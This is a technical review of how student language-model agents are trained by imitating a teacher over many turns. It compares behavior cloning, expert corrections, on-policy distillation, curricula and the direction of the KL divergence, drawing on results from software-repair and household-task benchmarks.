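In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students trained by behavior cloning drifted from their teacher. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were software-repair agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted ten bugs 50 times.

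At every turn, Lauffer and colleagues took the complete history so far and used an embedding model to turn it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Embedding models give similar lists to texts with similar content. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to small groups of histories from the teacher and from each student, and compared the two with the Fréchet distance:

$$\|\mu_T-\mu_S\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_T+\Sigma_S-2(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S)^{1/2}\right).$$

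The first term compares the teacher's and student's average histories, μ, and the second compares how their histories vary around those averages, given by the covariance matrices Σ. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose steadily. The distance between different samples of the teacher's own histories stayed very low, so random variation does not explain the rise.

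The early dip may occur because both agents start by reading mostly the same files. By turn 30, they have often committed to different explanations of the bug. In one example from Lauffer and colleagues, a student failed to find the bug in its first 29 turns.

The distance measures covariate shift because it compares the situations that the teacher and student face. It doesn't measure loss, because it doesn't include the student's next action or the test results. In the moto repair, a student could read the files in a different order from the teacher and still make the correct one-line fix. A student who followed the teacher's route but mistyped one variable name would have a smaller distance and a larger loss. Because each history contains all the earlier turns, an early detour also keeps adding to the distance after the student has recovered.

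Lauffer and colleagues also calculated a KL divergence, which followed a similar pattern. This KL compares the distributions of embedded histories, whereas the KL used as a training loss compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to their next action.

### Letting the teacher finish

To reduce the shift, Lauffer and colleagues created *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts a repair, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the teacher takes over and finishes it. The teacher receives the earlier turns rewritten in its own format, with no hint that another model wrote them. The student then trains only on the teacher's turns from repairs that passed the tests.

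Unlike in DAgger, the teacher carries out its own actions until the run ends, so the developer can test the finished repair. When the 32-billion-parameter student began the run and the teacher finished it, 62.3% of runs passed, compared with 36% when the student worked alone on problems from the same collection. The teacher could therefore recover from many of the student's early mistakes.

That student had already learned from 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. The table shows how many of the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified the student fixed after further training.

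| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 cloned | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 cloned | 40.0% |

The loss was always cross-entropy on the teacher's actions, which equals forward KL up to a constant, so a different divergence cannot explain the improvement. The corrections changed the states in which the student saw those actions.

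The gap between 36.0% and 39.0% is only 15 problems, and the standard error of one score is about 2 percentage points. A comparison with nearly equal amounts of data gives somewhat stronger evidence. The model trained on 961 corrected and 961 cloned trajectories solved 23 more problems than the model trained on 2,000 cloned ones.

The benchmark also has known flaws. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. All the students faced the same tests, so there is no obvious reason for the flaws to favor corrections, but a lead of 15 is less convincing with this many faulty problems.

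Training on its own turns hurt the larger student. When Lauffer and colleagues included those turns in the loss along with the teacher's corrections, the student solved only 31.8%, almost the same as before the additional training. Training it on its own complete trajectories also sharply lowered its score, even though all of them had passed the tests. Training the 7-billion-parameter student on its own trajectories did not lower its score, but improved it little or not at all.

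Unlike on-policy distillation, this kind of training gives the student no new information about the teacher's choices. If a student with action probabilities Q trains on all its own actions, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[\nabla\log Q(a)\big]=\sum_a\nabla Q(a)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Keeping only successful runs makes the gradient nonzero, but it also reinforces every action the student took in those runs, good or bad. Some runs passed the tests despite long stretches of useless repetition. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run that repeated the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's runs met either criterion, but leaving them in reduced its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

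The student did not clearly learn to escape such loops from the corrections. When it was trained on 3,000 cloned trajectories, a language model classified 50.0% of its runs that ended without a patch as stuck in a loop, compared with 51.9% when it was trained on the even mixture.

A later switch from student to teacher was slightly better. With equal amounts of data, the student solved 31% of problems when the teacher took over by turn 6, 32.4% when the switch came between turns 7 and 15, and 32.6% when it came between turns 16 and 30. This order is consistent with corrections helping most after the student has drifted, but the largest gap is only eight problems. A run also had to last until the switch to be included, so the late group excludes any repair the student finished in its first 15 turns. The difference could therefore also come from the types of problem in each group.

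## On-policy distillation that breaks down over many turns

Lauffer and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's turns, whereas on-policy distillation trains it on its own. This should suit long tasks because the student learns from the teacher in the situations its own mistakes lead to. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TCOD* that on-policy distillation can fail completely with small students. The students' disagreement with the teacher rose during training, while their success rate fell almost to zero.

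### The written loss and the one that probably ran

The main tests used ALFWorld's household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. On each turn, the student receives recent observations and a list of permitted actions, reasons in writing, and picks an action. It has 30 turns and either succeeds or fails. Other tests used WebShop (15 turns) and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments in text (30 turns).

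Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters learned from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning.

The paper writes the loss as forward KL on the student's trajectories:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

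The training code probably minimized reverse KL. The paper's settings list an "advantage function", a reinforcement learning term, and its code builds on the Trinity-RFT framework. The framework's documentation, AgentScope's *trinity.common.workflows.on_policy_distill_workflow module*, describes a teacher that scores only the tokens the student generated. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which is the reward log(P/Q) from the earlier gradient formula for reverse KL. The documentation for Swift, another training framework, also classifies this kind of update as reverse KL. So do SeanWang0027's notes in *ftb-sciworld-repro*, an informal repackaging of the *TCOD* code.

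Wang and colleagues report no comparison between the two directions. Their results therefore can't show whether forward KL would have prevented the failure.

### Rising KL and falling success

The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 students collapsed, with KL rising sharply as success fell. The two smallest Qwen2.5 students did the same, even though their teacher had trained on the task. Their responses also grew longer from turn to turn.

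Larger students learned successfully, and their KL fell from about 1,000 to about 60. If these figures are totals over a trajectory, as the formula implies, shorter runs explain part of the fall. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 28.7 turns before training and 14.7 afterwards. Even at a total of 60, Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing, because its bound is √(60/2), or about 5.5, and a failure rate can't exceed 1. Yet the 3-billion-parameter student solved 66% of tasks in familiar rooms.

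KL also increased with the turn number when this student learned from either teacher. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to compounding errors but do not identify its immediate cause. The student may be failing to match good predictions from the teacher, or its earlier mistakes may have led to states where the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

### A poor student or an unsure teacher

KL alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. In an invented example, an agent has four possible actions, and the teacher either puts most of its probability on one or spreads it over several.

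| | Clear teacher, hesitant student | Unsure teacher, confident student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.46, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Forward KL | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| Teacher's entropy | 0.17 | 1.39 |

Training teaches the hesitant student a useful action, but it only makes the confident student, whose teacher is unsure, more random. Reverse KL gives both cases the same loss, while forward KL gives the case with the unsure teacher more than three times as much loss as the other. The direction of KL could therefore affect how much unhelpful teacher feedback influences training, but testing this would require runs that change only the direction.

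Recording the teacher's entropy at each turn would help separate the explanations, though a teacher can have low entropy and still be wrong. A more direct test would stop the student at a given turn, let the teacher finish the task, and count how often it succeeds. If the teacher succeeds nearly as often as it does from its own states at that turn, its guidance is still useful and the high KL reflects poor imitation. In Lauffer and colleagues' software repair tasks, the teacher could often finish repairs that the student had started.

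The test also has to separate the effect of a mistake from the effect of turn number. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) does this for customer-service tasks by subtracting the average at each turn number and aligning runs at their first error. It found only a weak trend across turns, but within a turn, KL per token fell from a peak of 0.62 to 0.37.

A falling teacher probability for the student's tokens is not enough to show that KL is rising. For a student Q and teacher P,

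$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[\log P(a)]=\text{entropy of }Q+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher's perplexity on student text grew along the trajectory and that longer training did not fix it. This supports the idea that the student drifts, but it doesn't measure KL alone. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which can grow because the student has become more random, even if KL stays the same.

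### KL can also fall with each turn

*TURNOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on ALFWorld with a 4-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL. The average KL per token in the last third of the reliably measured turns was only 31–42% of its value in the first third. The teacher's entropy was often lower too, so the teacher was not simply becoming less certain.

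Measuring KL per token rather than per turn may explain part of the conflict with *TCOD*. At a constant KL of 0.1 per token, a turn's total KL rises from 10 to 30 if its response grows from 100 to 300 tokens. The two studies also used different models and teachers.

Low KL late in a task need not mean that the student has learned what to do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student's earlier text makes much of the next response predictable to both models, as when it repeats a phrase or copies a format. If a share λ of both models' probability follows the same predictable pattern, they prove that

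$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S^{\text{free}}\,\|\,\pi_T^{\text{free}}),$$

where "free" refers to the remaining choices. Suppose 90% of the probability goes to a repeated phrase and the rest is split like the choices of student A and its teacher in the first section. The reverse KL then drops from 0.466 to 0.047, although the two models still disagree about what to do if they don't repeat the phrase.

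On ALFWorld, successful runs often had higher KL than failed ones, especially at later turns. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to failed agents getting stuck in loops that both models can predict. On a search task, failed runs had higher KL, but the gap was mostly in the early turns. These patterns fit the proposed mechanism, but they don't measure λ directly.

### Lengthening the task during training

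Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with two curricula that gradually give the student more of the task. Both limit the number of turns at training step n to

$$k=1+\lfloor n/\eta\rfloor,$$

where η controls how slowly the limit rises.

The *front-to-back* curriculum starts every run at the beginning and stops it after k turns. With η = 2, k starts at 1 and reaches the full 30 turns at step 58 of 250. The student practices the opening turns before training on states that depend on them. This resembles the Forward method, but uses one model for all turns instead of a separate policy for each.

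The *back-to-front* curriculum starts the student near the end of a successful teacher run. For a 12-turn run and k = 3, the program replays the teacher's first nine actions and the student continues from there. The loss covers only the student's turns. As k increases, the student takes over earlier, until it plays the whole task. This requires successful teacher runs, which Wang and colleagues collected by giving the teacher up to ten attempts per task.

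The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved by two Qwen2.5 students. The hard set contains 121 training tasks that the teacher failed in all ten attempts.

| Training | 3B, familiar rooms | 3B, new rooms | 3B, hard set | 7B, familiar rooms | 7B, new rooms | 7B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 8.3 |
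| Plain on-policy distillation | 65.7 | 60.5 | 10.7 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 13.2 |
| Back-to-front | 77.9 | 70.9 | 13.2 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 20.7 |
| Front-to-back | 81.4 | 79.2 | 9.9 | 82.1 | 76.1 | 18.2 |
| Teacher | 85.7 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 85.7 | 76.9 | 6.6 |

The curricula's largest gain over plain distillation was 18.7 points, for the smaller student in new rooms. The direction of KL can't explain this gain, because both curricula kept the same loss and changed the training states. The gap between supervised fine-tuning and plain distillation is harder to interpret, because the training states differ and the direction of KL probably does too.

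On the hard set, the larger student solved 25 tasks with the back-to-front curriculum and 16 with plain distillation, compared with 8 for the teacher. But choosing tasks because the teacher failed them biases the comparison against the teacher.

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 0.2% across the three environments with plain distillation and 18–19% with the curricula. The teacher averaged 30.3%. The curricula raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 27.6% to between 27.9% and 29.5%. They also reduced training time by up to 32% because early runs were shorter.

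Her77's informal rerun, *OPD / TCOD ALFWorld checkpoints*, found a smaller benefit. Her77 trained a 3-billion-parameter student and tested it on 274 tasks. Plain distillation solved an average of 206 tasks over six random seeds, and the front-to-back curriculum solved an average of 223 over seven, a gain of about 6 percentage points. Part of this gain came from avoiding unusually bad runs, since the worst plain run solved 173 tasks and the worst curriculum run solved 213.

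### Small students that did not collapse

Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, trained students with as few as 0.6 billion parameters without collapse, using a sampled form of reverse KL. The table compares success rates on ALFWorld only within each study, because test conditions differ between studies.

| Study and student | Teacher | Plain distillation | *TCOD* curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
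| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.6% | 0.3% | 23.7–25.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 90.8% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6% | 72.7% | 71.9% |

Small students that start out poorly do not always collapse. Before training, the smallest student in Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld tests solved no tasks, and the smallest in Tan and colleagues' tests solved 0.8%. Both had teachers trained on the task by reinforcement learning, which may have helped, but Wang and colleagues' smallest Qwen2.5 students collapsed even with a task-trained teacher. Zhou and colleagues also let students reason in thinking mode and rejected invalid actions without using up a turn, so these features of the setup could also matter.

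Software limits may also cause problems late in a task. SeanWang0027 reports that in the *TCOD* code for ScienceWorld, prompts exceed the length limit between turns 11 and 17. The program then stops calling the student, so the remaining turns have no student actions and contribute no gradient. This is one user's report and doesn't explain the collapse on ALFWorld, but it shows how a context limit could be mistaken for a failure to learn long tasks.

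The curriculum can still be useful when compute is limited. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 100 training steps took 1.87 hours with the front-to-back curriculum and 4.42 hours with plain distillation. After 1.87 hours, plain distillation had reached 73.5%, compared with 80.1% for the curriculum.

### Which turns the loss covers most

Plain distillation can also give later turns very little influence. In Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with the 4-billion-parameter student, the first turn contributed about a quarter of the total KL loss, and the first three turns together contributed nearly half. The last third of the reliably measured turns contributed only 3.6–4.5%. Few runs lasted that long, and the KL per token was lower in those turns. On the search task, the last third contributed 11–13%.

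Averages for late turns are also noisy because they come from fewer runs. Zhou and colleagues shortened runs during training to test whether the student could do without many of these turns. They used occasional full-length runs to measure where the KL was concentrated and how many turns successful runs needed. Ending most training runs earlier reduced the time for the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 4.42 to 1.96 hours, while success fell only from 83.0% to 82.8%.

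That result doesn't prove that late turns are unimportant, because the loss had given them almost no weight. With equal weight for every token, turn t with $n_t$ tokens receives a share $n_t/N$ of the weight, where N is the total number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues gradually shifted to equal weight for each of the T turns:

$$w_t=(1-\alpha)\frac{n_t}{N}+\frac{\alpha}{T},$$

with α rising from 0 to 1 during training. This raised the late turns' share of the loss from 1–3% to 13% early in training and 28% near the end. Success rose to 85.1%, and to 86.3% when they also shortened the runs. Giving all turns equal weight from the start worked almost as well, at 85.0%.

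Tan and colleagues also found the largest gap between teacher and student in early turns. The student's uncertainty fell during training in early turns but stayed high in later ones. They therefore weighted each turn by

$$w=1-(1-d)(1-u),$$

where d is its disagreement and u its uncertainty, both scaled from 0 to 1 within the run. A turn with d = 0.1 and u = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.82, so low disagreement alone doesn't remove it from training.

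They tested the weighting in a method that also used reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over three student sizes. Compared with equal weights, weighting turns by disagreement alone raised success on ALFWorld from 79.7% to 81.5% but lowered it on WebShop from 81.8% to 72.9%. Combining both measures gave 82.8% on ALFWorld and 84.9% on WebShop. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) also argues against using disagreement alone.

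Tan and colleagues conclude that early decisions often determine failure. The turn with the highest weight came, on average, 6.7% of the way through failed runs and 21.3% of the way through successful ones. But failed runs can last 50 turns, and if they do, the average success rate and run length imply that successful runs last about 16. Both average positions are then between the third and fourth turns, so the difference in percentages may only reflect the length of the runs.

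### What the guarantees assume about the teacher

Thinking Machines says its on-policy distillation drew inspiration from DAgger. DAgger's error bound is uHε′, where u is how much harm a mistake does if the teacher then takes over, H is the number of steps, and ε′ is how often the student errs on its own states. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that early mistakes can lead to histories where the teacher's advice is less reliable.

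On ALFWorld, where only final success counts, u can reach 1 if the teacher cannot recover. The bound then has the same form as behavior cloning's Hε, and may be larger because ε′ includes errors the student makes after leaving the teacher's usual states. The noisy-teacher theorem doesn't remove this problem because it assumes the same noise rate in every state.

A student can also fail when ε′ is low. If it is stuck in a loop that the teacher would continue, the two agree, but the student still fails. The bound accounts for this through the cost of the earlier action that led into the loop.

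The theory also doesn't guarantee that ordinary on-policy training will achieve a low ε′. DAgger keeps the data from every round, but Wang and colleagues discarded trajectories more than two model versions old, so a student that got worse would soon train mostly on its own worse attempts. In Liu and colleagues' two-step example, a learner can get stuck in this way under either direction of KL.

One possible remedy is to hide the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher. *State-OPD* (2026) does this by giving the teacher the current state of the interaction, while the student keeps its full history. In the theory, this amounts to choosing a different teacher, and the bound then depends on how well that teacher recovers from the student's mistakes.

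## Mixing teacher and student turns, and a divergence for each

Letting the teacher take some of the turns is another way to keep a run near states the teacher knows. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* introduces Guided-OPD, which does this with reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's. The paper also tests the other pairings with the same schedule of teacher turns, which isolates the direction of KL more directly than any other multi-turn experiment.

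### Who writes each response

On each turn, the teacher writes the response with probability β, and otherwise the student does. Both models see the same history. At training step n, the teacher's share is

$$\beta_n=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\pi n/200)\big)$$

for the first 200 steps and zero for the last 50. The teacher therefore takes 85% of turns at step 50, half at step 100 and 15% at step 150. The last 50 steps are plain on-policy distillation.

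The paper uses reverse KL on student turns to correct what the student does, and forward KL on teacher turns so that the student learns everything the teacher demonstrates. Reverse KL would work poorly on teacher turns because, as shown earlier, its gradient is very small for actions the student almost never takes.

By the chain rule, this pairing also gives each kind of turn a KL between complete responses, which the opposite pairing does not.

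The paper describes its objective as reverse KL on the student's states plus forward KL on the teacher's states, but this is exact only when one model takes every turn. At intermediate values of β, the model for each turn is drawn independently of which model took the earlier turns, so the two models usually write the history together. The divergence depends only on which model writes the current response, so both losses apply to these mixed histories.

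The experiments used the same three environments and turn limits (15 or 30) as *TCOD*, and the same 30-billion-parameter teacher as its Qwen3 tests. The table shows average success rates, with ALFWorld's familiar and new rooms counted separately.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy distillation | 11.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| *TCOD* curriculum (front-to-back) | 12.6% | 17.5% | 23.1% |
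| Guided-OPD | 15.0% | 19.9% | 25.4% |

The teacher averaged 27.7%. Plain distillation did not collapse even with the smallest student, unlike in *TCOD*, although both papers used the same training framework.

### Changing only the divergence

The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with all four pairings of divergence and turn type, keeping the cosine schedule. These are the average success rates:

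| | Forward KL on teacher turns | Reverse KL on teacher turns |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL on student turns | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| Forward KL on student turns | 17.0% | 15.5% |

Reverse KL was better than forward KL on student turns, by 2.9 or 2.4 points depending on the loss used on teacher turns. Forward KL was better on teacher turns, by 2.1 or 1.6 points depending on the loss used on student turns. The two effects are nearly additive, and the four pairings rank in the same order by partial-credit score and by number of turns per task.

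Plain distillation, which uses reverse KL throughout, had a success rate of 16.1%. Adding teacher turns, also with reverse KL, raised it to 17.8%, and switching those turns to forward KL raised it to 19.9%. In this experiment, changing the divergence on teacher turns helped about as much as adding them.

These differences are small, and some may be noise. With one attempt per test task, sampling error would be about 1.5 points on each average, and the settings list a single random seed. Replacing the cosine schedule with a linear one lowered success to 17.0%, even though the two schedules never differ by more than about 0.1 in β. That drop is as large as the biggest effect of changing the divergence. The paper reports these results only as averages over all three environments, so they can't show whether the divergence matters more at 30 turns than at 15.

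Piskorz and colleagues provide partial support from single-response arithmetic puzzles. They generated training text from a range of blends between student and teacher. At one learning rate, accuracy with forward KL varied by only 5.2 percentage points across the blends. Accuracy with reverse KL varied much more and, at the lower learning rate, was highest when the training text was closer to the student's own. This fits the weak results of reverse KL on teacher turns but doesn't explain why forward KL did worse on student turns.

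*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for reverse KL on the student's own trajectories. The student is an orchestrator, a model that delegates parts of a task to other agents. When one of those agents reports a problem, the orchestrator's model turns the report into written advice, then acts as the teacher with that advice in its prompt. On GAIA2, a test of digital assistants in changing environments, reverse KL scored 49.2, Jensen–Shannon 45.3 and forward KL 43.0. But training also rewarded successful runs, and the divergences differ in size, so changing the divergence may also have changed how much the advice counted relative to the reward.

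Reverse KL can fail badly if the student never tries what it needs to learn. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the teacher has a record of earlier attempts in its prompt and the student does not. On two tasks, forward KL on the teacher's trajectories gave the student 96.7% and 98.4% of the benefit of having the record, while reverse KL on the student's trajectories gave it 9.1% and 0.4%. The two methods differed in both the divergence and the trajectories, and both are part of the paper's explanation, which is that the student rarely made the good decisions that the record leads to, so the teacher had no chance to reinforce them.

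### Replaying the teacher's prefixes

Running a live environment throughout training takes substantial resources. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reusing recorded teacher trajectories. The program picks a turn from a recording and gives the student everything before it. The student writes its own response, and training minimizes the reverse KL to the teacher on each token. The program never executes the response, so the next example also starts from a recorded prefix.

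Liao and colleagues describe a "prefix trap" with two layers. The first is that errors still compound over time even if the environment is removed from training, because the deployed student's earlier actions affect its later steps. The second is a conflict over which prefixes to use. The student's own prefixes are relevant, but the teacher may give poor advice on them. The teacher's advice is reliable on its own prefixes, but these may not resemble what the student will face.

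Their theorem adds up both problems over H turns. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of the student's own prefixes at turn t, $\rho_t$ the distribution used in training, B the largest possible loss on one turn, and $e_t$ the error from using the teacher's advice in place of an ideal target. The gap between the ideal training objective and the replayed one is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(d_t,\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[e_t]\Big).$$

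The theorem alone gives no growth rate in H, but one follows if we assume that the student departs from the teacher with probability at most ε per turn. The total variation at turn t is then at most (t − 1)ε, and the first part of the sum is at most BεH(H − 1). This is the classical quadratic growth, but here it limits a difference between training objectives rather than a loss of reward. The divergence affects this part only through B, so the growth with H is the same for every divergence considered here. B is 1 for total variation and ln 2 for Jensen–Shannon. For KL, it depends on the smallest probability in the target, and is about 14 per token if that probability is one in a million.

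Liao and colleagues derive a weight to favor prefixes that the student could plausibly have reached. The weight is based on the ratio of the student's to the teacher's probability for all the actions recorded so far. This ratio usually shrinks with every turn and varies a lot between recordings, so they replace it with a schedule that samples turn t in proportion to 0.6^t. In a 16-turn recording, 78% of the training examples come from the first three turns and 1% from turn 10 onwards.

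The theorem doesn't justify this schedule. The original weight favors some histories over others *at the same turn* and leaves each turn's total weight unchanged, whereas the schedule moves weight from late turns to early ones. The schedule would also be a poor fit for long software repairs, because with 100-turn recordings, probably none of the 51,200 examples drawn in training would come from turn 30 or later.

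The tests covered mathematics, with up to 16 calls to a Python tool, and search questions, with up to 4 tool calls. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's score | Online distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B teacher, 4B student | 55.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 8B teacher, 4B student | 49.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| 30B teacher, 4B student | 62.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
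| 30B teacher, 8B student | 62.7 | 56.5 | 56.8 |

Replay and online distillation scored within 0.1 points of each other on search. Replay was at least four times faster per rollout, or more than twice as fast if the teacher had to make new recordings first.

Liao and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to a wide gap between teacher and student, which makes the teacher less reliable on the student's prefixes. But the accuracy gap was widest with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, and the 4-billion-parameter student gained least with that teacher. Their explanation is better supported by a test in which they kept the teacher's targets but took the prefixes from other models. The student did worse with prefixes from larger or stronger models than with the teacher's own.

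Replay and online distillation both used reverse KL, so the divergence can't explain the difference between them. The schedule might, because online distillation weighted all turns equally. Replay had a much larger advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the same recordings, scoring 57.2 with the 4-billion-parameter teacher while fine-tuning scored 46.1. Replay and fine-tuning both start each turn from the teacher's history, but fine-tuning uses forward KL on the teacher's response and replay uses reverse KL on the student's. The divergence may not explain this larger gap, because fine-tuning also used a learning rate that peaked 50 times higher, and it barely improved on the student's starting score of 45.0.

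### Cloning first, then practice

In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of four tasks: airline customer service, telecom customer service, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and sudoku with up to 60 turns. They then combined the experts into one student, which trained first with forward KL on the experts' trajectories and then with reverse KL on its own.

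Clones of a single expert performed about as well as the expert. On sudoku, the longest task, an 8-billion-parameter clone solved 93.2% of games and its expert solved 92.8%. The clone and expert shared a base model, so the clone could probably represent the expert. If so, the theory for log loss predicts that longer tasks don't automatically make the clone worse.

Cloning all four experts at once caused problems on the telecom task. The table shows how often the student succeeded in all four attempts.

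| Training | 8B student | 30B student |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task expert | 67.8% | 76.4% |
| Phase one only | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Phase two only | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Both phases | 69.4% | 74.7% |

Since single-task cloning worked, Wang and colleagues rule out exposure bias as the main cause and blame mass-covering, in which the student averages over more behaviors than it can represent. In a test with two tasks, they used the finished two-phase model to remove the 18% of training tokens to which it assigned a lower probability than the expert did. Cloning on the remaining tokens, with twice as many trajectories, reduced the telecom drop from 9.9 points to 0.8. The loss was still forward KL, so removing conflicting behaviors from the data can achieve much of what reverse KL was meant to achieve. However, the filter depended on a model already trained with reverse KL.

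Reverse KL alone may not explain the gain from phase two, because the student also switches to training on its own trajectories. Running phase two with forward KL on those trajectories would separate the effects of the two changes.

### When the teacher's probabilities are hidden

Reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for each of the student's tokens, which many commercial models don't provide. A developer without those probabilities can still change which prefixes the student is trained on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) mix student and teacher turns within each software repair task. They collect the teacher's response at every turn, even when the student acts, and train the student on those responses with cross-entropy. The teacher takes every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the rest.

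The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each student fixed, with at most 100 interactions per bug.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher's answers on shared trajectories | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The first and last rows both use forward KL, so the direction of the KL can't explain the gains of 4.4 and 6.4 points. Besides the prefixes, the number of trajectories and the way they were filtered also differ. Fine-tuning used 684 trajectories that passed the tests, while the DAgger method collected 512 new ones per round and kept any that submitted a patch. The standard error of each score is about 2 points.

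Li and colleagues also measured reverse KL on the 4-billion-parameter student's own states. After about 3,000 training samples, it was roughly 0.126 for on-policy distillation, which minimizes this quantity directly, and 0.10 for the method trained with forward KL. So early in training, training on better states reduced reverse KL more than directly minimizing it on worse ones. But the student rarely took several turns in a row during training. With the teacher taking 60% of turns, the student had only a 6.4% chance of taking any given three consecutive turns, while at test time it takes all of them.

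### What the multi-turn studies varied

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Turns | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided-OPD, four pairings | KL direction on each kind of turn | Schedule of teacher turns | Up to 15 or 30 | Reverse KL on student turns: +2.6 points on average; forward KL on teacher turns: +1.8 |
| Guided-OPD with reverse KL throughout, against plain distillation | Who takes the turns | Reverse KL | Up to 15 or 30 | Teacher turns: +1.7 points |
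| Feng and colleagues | Divergence | Student's own trajectories, plus a reward | Several delegations per task | Reverse over forward KL: +6.2 points |
| Liao and colleagues | Source and weighting of prefixes | Reverse KL | Up to 16 tool calls (mathematics) or 4 (search) | Replay: +0.3 to +2.7 points in mathematics, −0.1 in search |
| Li and colleagues, against fine-tuning | Source and filtering of trajectories | Forward KL | Up to 100 | Shared trajectories: +4.4 and +6.4 points |
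| Wang and colleagues | Both choices together | Tasks and experts | Up to 60 (sudoku) | Adding phase two: +4.5 and +8.9 points on telecom |

None of these studies compares the two directions of KL across different task lengths. Zhao and colleagues compared them across different sources of prefixes, but each of their tasks ended after a single response.

### The missing experiment

Such an experiment needs a task that gets longer without getting harder. An agent could rename a field across 10, 20, 40 or 80 files, one per turn, with the same mix of easy and difficult files at every length. A wrong name would break the files that depend on it until the agent fixed it. In one version, a test would report the break immediately, and in another the agent would have to notice it. Each run would get a final pass or fail and also earn a point for every turn on which the code works, because a pass rate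 cannot show quadratic growth when the error rate per turn is constant.

Four combinations of KL direction and prefixes, four lengths and five random seeds make 80 training runs. Repeating them with a student of the teacher's size and a much smaller one would show whether the direction matters only when the student can't represent the teacher. Every run should use the teacher's full next-token probabilities, and each combination needs its own learning rate because reverse KL is sensitive to it. The number of trajectories should be the same at every length, as in the log-loss bounds. A smaller set of runs with the same total number of turns at every length could then be used to measure how much of any benefit from longer tasks comes from the extra practice.

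The slope of the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of turns measures how errors compound. A slope of 1 means linear growth and 2 means quadratic. If forward and reverse KL give parallel lines, the choice of divergence changes the loss only by a constant factor, not how it grows with the number of turns. If the losses at 10 and 80 turns each have a standard error of 10%, each slope has a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of 0.2 between the forward and reverse KL slopes would be about twice its standard error.

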